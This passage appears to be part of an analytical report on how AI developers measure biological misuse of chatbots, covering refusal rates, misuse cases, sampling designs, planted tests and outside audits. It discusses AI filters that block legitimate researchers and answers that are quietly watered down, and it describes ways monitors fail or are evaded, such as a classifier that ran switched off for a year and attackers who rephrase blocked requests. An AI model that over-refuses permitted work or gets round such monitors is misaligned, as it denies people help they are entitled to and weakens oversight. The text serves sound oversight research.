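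The gap between 0.05% and 5% mainly reflects how much each filter was meant to cover. Anthropic describes a safety margin around the content it wants to block. Requests inside the margin are very likely harmless, but Fable 5's filter blocks them anyway in case the classifier has put the boundary in the wrong place. A block inside the margin therefore doesn't imply misuse, and it would be wrong to count it as "attempted misuse".

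As with false alarms, a refusal rate that is low overall can be high in one field. If biology made up 1% of traffic and every refusal fell on biology, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter refused 5% of biology requests.

The first version of the constitutional classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic, almost eight times the newer rate, yet Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* described the increase in refusals on Claude.ai as not statistically significant. A rate this low can be hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample and still produce many refusals at scale. For example, 0.38% is 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations and 3.8 million in a billion.

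Anthropic measured protection separately, by testing known attacks. In automated tests, the first version of this protection cut the share of successful attempts to get round Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. For the newer version, testers spent more than 1,700 hours looking for one method that would make the model answer all eight target questions as fully as an unprotected model would, and none succeeded. This is good evidence against a method that works on everything, but a method that worked on seven of the eight questions would also have counted as a failed attack. None of these results shows how many people outside the tests were trying to get round the safeguards.

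### Researchers whom the filters block by mistake

None of the rates from real traffic distinguishes scientists from other users, so the best figures on legitimate research still come from outside tests such as the one by Wintermute and colleagues.

Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by 85%, but blocks affecting researchers may have fallen by much less. Anthropic expected the change to help mainly students, healthcare professionals, and people who wanted to understand symptoms or laboratory results. If those groups had accounted for 85 of every 100 blocks and professional biologists for the other 15, Anthropic could have achieved the whole cut by no longer blocking those groups, and biologists would have been blocked as often as before.

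Some developers now try to reduce these mistakes by vetting users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that the company offers only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners. In The New York Times, Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called for limiting the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers. Vetting provides information that a request's text lacks. It also makes block rates harder to compare, since the same question can be blocked for one user and answered for another.

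### What OpenAI's tests measure

OpenAI has run a monitor for biological and chemical threats since it released its o3 and o4-mini models, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The monitor looks for prompts related to dangerous materials and instructs the model to withhold harmful advice. AI CERTs, a company that sells professional certificates, reports that the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulations.

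That second-hand figure is a kind of recall. It is the share of prompts already identified as risky, not of real traffic, that the monitor correctly blocked. It doesn't give a false-positive rate or show how the monitor would handle an attacker who noticed a block and rephrased the request.

The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have a similar limit. One set uses conversations based on examples from real use, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Another set uses prompts that other AI models wrote to get past the safeguards, including prompts about biology. Because OpenAI asked for harmful requests, it can measure how often the model refuses them. It ran both sets without its other safeguards, so the results describe the model, not the whole system.

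These choices make sense for comparing models, because a random sample of traffic would contain so few dangerous requests that even a large improvement might not show up. But a 5% failure rate on a difficult test doesn't mean that 5% of dangerous requests succeed, much less that 5% of users are dangerous.

OpenAI's refusals are also becoming harder to count. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to judge whether an answer is safe, rather than just choose between answering and refusing. A biologist who asks for a detailed procedure may get only a general explanation. She might find it as unhelpful as a refusal, but a count of refusals would not include it.

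The model's caution can now depend on the user too. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits, covering more dual-use subjects, to users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI flagged more people, refusals would rise even with no change in what people asked. A virologist flagged by mistake could also be refused repeatedly, and each refusal would look like a separate incident in the records.

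### Five cases and a sweep

Anthropic published its most detailed information about biological misuse in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Its five biological cases concern a mosquito-borne virus, bird flu, the family of viruses that includes smallpox, animal venoms, and toxins. Anthropic had noticed that some users were hiding their location or the purpose of their work. It didn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, so the cases aren't confirmed attempts to build weapons.

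In the first case, the biology classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application, and those blocks led to a wider investigation. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the safeguards on stronger models, including the classifier, confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these had helped mostly with clerical parts of the research.

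The classifier allowed the third case, another grant application, because the project aimed to weaken a virus. It also allowed most of the work on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed it to keep beginners away from known weapons, but these projects involved experts studying new compounds that might become medicines. So in three of the five cases, a count of blocked requests would have missed most or all of the activity that later concerned investigators.

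Counts of banned accounts can include bans for reasons other than biological misuse. Anthropic said it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases because the users were in regions where it doesn't offer Claude, so those bans confirm only that the users broke a rule about location. Several people can also share one account. The account in the third case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Only one of them wrote the grant application, in about an hour.

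Banning an account may not end the activity either. In the first case, the operator of the platform that served the researchers returned within days. Some of its traffic came through zero-retention services, and it later sent some sensitive requests to other companies' models, so no single developer had a complete record.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This is closer to a count than the five chosen cases are, but each effort could be one message or thousands. Anthropic had also selected the institutions because they were a concern, so the result can't be extended to other users. It didn't report how many conversations it searched or how many efforts it considered dual-use.

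Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably determine what an expert intends, and that the safest way to offer help with advanced biology is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion well, but they also suggest a difficulty with trusted-user programmes. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Checking the researcher's employment would establish who they were, but not whether the project was wise or what others might do with the results.

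### A search of 133 million exchanges

A mistake led Anthropic to publish one much more complete set of numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block biological weapons content weren't running on the platforms where contractors tested and rated Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Nobody noticed because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the recording of flags.

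Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. The table shows what happened to the transcripts it flagged.

| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards | 378 |
| Left without either explanation | 62 |

Staff read all 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the deliberate tests. They found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Here a model flagged the conversations and people made the final judgement, so the result is a count of confirmed cases, which was zero in a population of known size.

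This is reassuring, within limits. Staff could find false alarms among the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged, but not dangerous conversations it had missed. To estimate how many it missed, they would have had to read some of the transcripts it didn't flag. The contractors were also doing paid work, mostly in short conversations, so their conversations may have little in common with the public's.

The deliberate tests leave another gap, because the testers' job was to ask for harmful material and real misuse could easily go unnoticed among their transcripts. If 30 random transcripts out of 378 contain no misuse, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be misuse at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person as a tester, but considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk.

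The episode also weakens the claim that monitoring covers all traffic. Anthropic said the discovery made other undetected gaps more likely, and Zvi agreed that this was the right concern. A monitoring team that reports no cases therefore needs to show that its monitor was running.

### Whether to publish a count of attempts

Anthropic's threat report gives no total for attempted or confirmed biological misuse. It says that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons.

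One reason for caution is that publishing a total could help attackers. If a group made 40 attempts in three months and the developer announced that it had caught three in that time, the group would know that at least 37 had gone undetected. Details of individual cases could reveal more, including which behaviour had attracted attention. When Anthropic (2025) published an earlier risk report, it removed text that would have increased the risk of misuse, and some commercially sensitive text.

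Publication could also hurt innocent people. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques in its five cases, partly because exposure could endanger the working scientists involved. A total would also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Anthropic's cases would add at least five attempts to the total if the definition required only worrying research and an effort to hide something, but none if it required proof of intent.

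One argument for disclosure is that outsiders can check little of what developers say. A developer can justify tightening or loosening a biology filter with evidence that nobody else has. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues for independent verification because Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence. Rep. Casar's office made a similar complaint about security incidents involving Anthropic's models, saying that outsiders can't evaluate the company's assurances while it withholds the logs.

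Governments and other developers could also act on the information. Anthropic argues that AI companies now see signs of dangerous research that governments can't, and that early warning could allow a political or legal response. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) said governments should require developers to disclose risks and incidents on an ongoing basis.

The security argument is convincing for details of cases and detection methods. It is weaker for an annual total published after a delay and only as a range, such as "10 to 50". Such a total would combine many groups' attempts, so one group could learn little about its own. The contractor review also shows that a company can publish, without identifying anyone, how many conversations it searched, flagged, read and confirmed.

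A total would still include only the attempts that the developer caught. To estimate how many it missed, outsiders would need to know what share of disguised requests the monitor catches, but that figure would also be especially useful to attackers.

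## Designing a measurement that outsiders can check

Suppose nobody knows how many of the earlier service's billion monthly conversations are dangerous. A screen that checks all of them flags 0.1%, or a million. Reviewers read 10,000 of the flagged conversations, picked at random, and find 5 dangerous ones. Since they read one in a hundred, they estimate that the screen caught about 500 dangerous conversations that month. With only five cases found, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 160 to 1,170.

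This estimate excludes dangerous conversations that the screen missed, so the reviewers also check a random million of the 999 million unflagged conversations and find none that are dangerous. By the rule of three, the unflagged conversations could include up to about 3,000 dangerous ones. Adding the two upper limits gives about 4,200 for the whole service, which is slightly cautious because it assumes that both samples undercounted by chance.

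These results don't show whether the screen works. It may have caught every dangerous conversation, or it may have caught 500 and missed 3,000, a recall of one in seven.

The table shows what the reviewers would gain by reading more conversations, assuming they kept finding dangerous ones at the same rate among those flagged and found none among the rest.

| Flagged conversations read | Unflagged conversations checked | Range for flagged cases | Limit for missed cases | Limit for the total |
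|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 160 to 1,170 | 3,000 | 4,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 million | 370 to 660 | 3,000 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 160 to 1,170 | 300 | 1,500 |

Reading ten times as many flags gives a much better estimate of what the screen caught but barely lowers the upper limit on the total. Most of the uncertainty comes from what the screen missed, and reducing it takes an enormous sample. Reading a million unflagged conversations would take as long as reading every flag, so a more thorough model would have to do most of the checking, with people reading only what it selected. A count of zero could then leave out conversations that the model failed to select.

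### Choosing what to read by risk score

Pinterest samples more flexibly. As Dobi and colleagues describe, its safety models give each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to enter the daily sample. Applied to conversations, which each count once, the chance of selection would be proportional to

*s* + ε,

where *s* is the risk score and ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring conversations some chance. The score affects only what Pinterest checks. A separate model decides whether a post breaks a rule, and Pinterest tests that model against the majority vote of three human reviewers before it relies on the results.

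To undo the uneven selection, each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A dangerous conversation with a 1-in-100 chance stands for 100 conversations, and one with a 1-in-100,000 chance stands for 100,000. A single surprising find can therefore dominate the estimate. Pinterest watches for this by calculating an effective sample size,

(Σ *a*ᵢ)² / Σ *a*ᵢ²,

where *a*ᵢ is the weight of item *i*. If nine items have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is 100² / 8,290, or about 1.2. The ten items are worth little more than one.

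Guided sampling finds more cases for the same effort, but it is weaker at ruling out cases that the scores miss. Suppose 10 million unflagged conversations scored just below the screen's cutoff. The reviewers take half of their million from these and half from the other 989 million, and again find nothing. At most about 60 dangerous conversations remain among the 10 million. The limit for the other 989 million, where a well-disguised request would probably be, rises to about 5,900 because that sample is now half as large.

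*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (2020) recommends reporting an upper limit when one item in 10,000 to 100,000 breaks a rule. Biological misuse is probably rarer still, so the advice fits it even better. It is more honest to report the reviewers' results as "fewer than about 4,200" than as "about 500".

Pinterest keeps its actual rates for sensitive subjects confidential, but it has published its formulas and a simulation that outsiders can use to test the method. An AI developer could do the same, even if it were only partly persuaded that it should disclose misuse counts.

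### Planting harmless tests

Developers can measure how much a screen misses by planting conversations that it should catch. Experts could write 1,000 requests worded as an attacker might word them but about an invented organism, so that neither the questions nor the answers would help anyone cause harm. If the screen flags 900, its recall on the tests is 90%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

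The reviewers can miss things too, so the developer also slips 100 tests into the flagged conversations they read. If they recognise 80, their recall is 80%. The estimate for the whole service becomes

500 / (0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 690,

with a range of about 225 to 1,620 from the uncertainty in the original sample. That upper limit is well under half of the earlier 4,200, and the developer didn't have to check another nine million conversations.

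The estimate improves only if the screen catches real dangerous requests as often as it catches the test requests. If it catches only 30% of the real ones, the estimate should be about 2,100. Making the tests harmless can also make them less realistic. For example, a screen that relies partly on the names of real organisms might miss a test request that names an invented one, even if it would have caught the same request with a real name.

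Airports have the same difficulty. Many of them project stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags and record how often staff notice. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that staff at one European airport caught 88% of these tests. They also had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and concluded that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If staff caught all of the unrealistic images, their hit rate for the realistic ones would be

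(88 − 34) / 66 ≈ 82%.

People also miss more threats when threats are rare. That is a problem for reviewers who read 2,000 flagged conversations for every dangerous one. Regular tests give reviewers more threats to find and feedback on how well they are doing, which is one reason airports use them.

Planted tests can also show whether a monitor is running at all. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year before anyone noticed. A daily test conversation on each platform would probably have exposed the gap within a day.

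For outsiders to trust the results, someone other than the developer should write the tests and keep the answers. This has been done with the tools that companies use to check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous organism's DNA. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. NIST, the US standards agency, prepared 999 DNA sequences, about half of them concerning, and sent them without labels to the developers of four screening tools. It ran two more tools itself. All six caught at least 95% of the concerning sequences. When a tool's result differed from NIST's label, the usual cause was a different definition of "concerning" or a different search method.

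An independent body could send the same test conversations to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and publish each company's recall. The companies would first need a shared definition of a dangerous request, which will be harder to agree on than a definition of dangerous DNA. NIST chose sequences it considered clear-cut, and the tools still disagreed about 8% of them. A set of this size also couldn't measure false positives well enough, because a screen with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce an average of 0.5 false positives on 500 harmless examples.

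### Letting outside researchers choose the questions

Anthropic's 2026 pilot let three outside groups study ordinary use, rather than check a screen as planted tests do: Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis, and its staff read every cluster name and description before sharing the results. The last two columns show how much of the open-ended results Anthropic altered or removed because those results described ways around its safeguards.

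| Group | Product | Subject | Clusters affected | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | How people and AI divide up work | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

According to Anthropic, the groups' contracts let the company review results on only four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The company could not block a finding for being embarrassing. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described its method, but the groups drew their own conclusions. It also released the aggregated results that each group received, so anyone can redo the analysis.

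The pilot was less independent in other ways. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and helped them phrase their questions. Other researchers can check a group's arithmetic but not whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive. The partnerships began in February, and only Stanford had finished its paper when Anthropic announced the results in August.

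*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford results. In 72% of conversations, the person led and Claude assisted. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and people actively tried to fix the problem in 79% of those conversations.

The Stanford team's methods show how hard it is to test questions without seeing the real conversations. For each question, the team labelled 10 conversations from the public WildChat collection by hand and compared its labels with a Claude model's. At first, the labels matched 56% of the time. The team revised the questions until all the labels matched, but a perfect score on 10 conversations is compatible with a true accuracy of only 74%. Even that figure is optimistic, because the team had revised the questions using the same conversations.

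The team then ran its questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied. It measured this with

*H* / log *K*,

where *K* is the number of possible answers and *H* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the conversations are spread across them. A score of 0 means every conversation got the same answer, and 1 means a perfectly even spread. A question about how much was at stake in each task scored 0.75. This is a useful check for questions that put nearly everything in one category, but a model that answered at random would score almost 1.

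A question that passed these tests could still fail on real Claude traffic, which is less casual than WildChat. The risk would be greater in a biology study, because WildChat probably contains few professional research requests.

METR had a better check for one of its questions, which was how long a task would have taken without AI. It compared Claude's estimates with actual times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated. A biology study could similarly compare the model's labels with labels from the scientists themselves.

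The published accounts of the Stanford data also disagree about what Anthropic removed. Shao and colleagues write that it removed conversations that broke its usage policies. Anthropic says it altered or removed only the results about getting around safeguards. Someone who found no biological misuse in the Stanford data would interpret that very differently depending on which account they had read.

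### What the privacy audit tested

Anthropic gave the results of all three studies to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London before publication. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available on request, to try to identify users or learn private facts about them.

Anthropic had written down in advance what would count as a failure. The list included linking a named person to a conversation, working out a sensitive fact about someone, exposing a small group, and revealing an organisation's private plans. Anthropic assumed a capable attacker who could use any public information and the best AI models, but had no access to its systems. An attacker could succeed just by narrowing a sensitive conversation down to 20 real people.

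The lab couldn't identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to change how it writes descriptions and to run the lab's method on future releases itself. A small biology laboratory would face a similar risk if a description repeated the name of an unusual technique.

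Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit doesn't adequately rule out their attack, in which someone plants conversations to expose another user's. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than seems practical. The criticism is fair, but two weeks of failed attempts by specialists is still better evidence than a developer's own assurance.

The audit also covered only privacy, and nobody outside Anthropic tested whether the categories and percentages were correct. An accuracy audit could use the planted conversations described above, but the testers would have to add them directly to the study's sample. If they sent 1,000 tests to a service with a billion conversations, a random sample of 250,000 would include any of them only about a fifth of the time.

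### Public datasets and donated histories

Anyone can read the conversations in public collections such as WildChat, so outsiders can check how they were labeled. If two researchers disagree about whether a request concerns biology, they can look at the same text. This makes the collections useful for comparing classifiers or finding out which harmless biology questions a filter blocks.

Public collections of chatbot conversations are a poor guide to how common any type of request is. Anthropic found that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators, while LMSYS has more conversations in which people test a model's abilities and limits. People who test limits may well ask about dangerous subjects out of curiosity, so a count of misuse-adjacent requests in LMSYS could greatly overstate how common they are in ordinary use.

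Donated histories are past conversations that users agree to share. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used histories from 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States, who had sent more than 1.1 million prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. The researchers divided these into about 395,000 conversations, labelled 4,000 by hand as finance, health or other, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier identified about 41,500 usable health conversations.

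The study had no category for life-science research, and the volunteers probably included very few scientists. If one in 600 people sent advanced scientific messages, as on ChatGPT at the end of 2025, the sample would contain about four such people. A study of biology would need to recruit biologists directly, for example by inviting a random selection of people who had recently published papers. With 500 participants, the margin of error for a typical percentage would be about 4 percentage points.

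Such a study could show things that developers' published counts don't. Donated histories can cover several companies' products, so researchers could see whether a biologist asked ChatGPT the same question after Claude refused to answer it. They could count how many people gave up or stopped using a product after a refusal. They could also ask participants what they were trying to do, which would help distinguish reading from data analysis and real laboratory problems from coursework.

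The results would still depend on who took part. Scientists with confidential projects might decline or delete their most interesting conversations, and people planning an attack wouldn't volunteer. The privacy risk is also greater than with published counts. Zaman and Garimella showed how much a model can infer from histories of this kind. They had their university's ethics approval, allowed only their immediate team to see the data, and left data on caste out of their analysis because it was so sensitive.

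| Method | Who can read the conversations | What it could show about biology | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside studies of a developer's data | No outside researchers | What a company's users ask for, and how often | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Public datasets | Anyone | Whether a classifier sorts biology questions correctly | The users are unrepresentative |
| Donated histories | Researchers, with consent | How biologists use several products and respond to refusals | Volunteers may differ from other biologists |
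| Two-stage sampling with planted tests | A few of the developer's reviewers | A range for the number of dangerous requests | The tests may be easier to catch than real requests |

The methods would work best together. Donated conversations that biologists had labelled themselves could replace WildChat for testing questions. An outside group could then apply the improved questions to a developer's full traffic, which would provide a much larger sample that doesn't depend on volunteers.

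### What a usage report should state

A percentage can be misread when a summary omits which conversations it covers. The abstract of the Stanford paper says that Claude actively taught the user something in 67% of conversations, but that figure excludes the roughly 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn anything. The 117,544 teaching conversations are 47% of the full sample. Anthropic's summary says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. The paper's figure is 56% of the conversations that contained an assessable task. Since 34% of all conversations contained none, the share of all conversations is about 37%.

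The checklist below would let readers catch such differences. The last column applies it to the Stanford study, which discloses more about its methods than most studies do.

| Item | What a report should state | The Stanford study |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whether it counts messages, conversations, sessions or accounts | Conversations |
| Denominator | The total behind each percentage, including how many records were "not applicable" | Differs between results |
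| Exclusions | Which products, plans, customers and dates are missing | Covers only Free, Pro and Max users of Claude.ai, from 25 April to 9 May 2026 |
| Definitions | The exact questions and categories, and for biology, how it treats health questions and coursework | Published in an appendix, but with no focus on biology |
| Thresholds | The minimum number of accounts and conversations in a group | No figures given |
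| Error rates | Recall and false-positive rate for each important category, and the size and source of the test | Agreement on 10 WildChat conversations per question |
| Redactions | How much the developer altered or removed, and by what rule | 4.28% of conversations, with conflicting accounts of the rule |

EU law now requires some reporting from OpenAI because the European Commission has placed ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties for ChatGPT's search function include risk assessments, independent audits, data access and transparency reporting. These duties are general, and it isn't clear that they would require OpenAI to publish counts of biology requests or the error rates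 of those counts.
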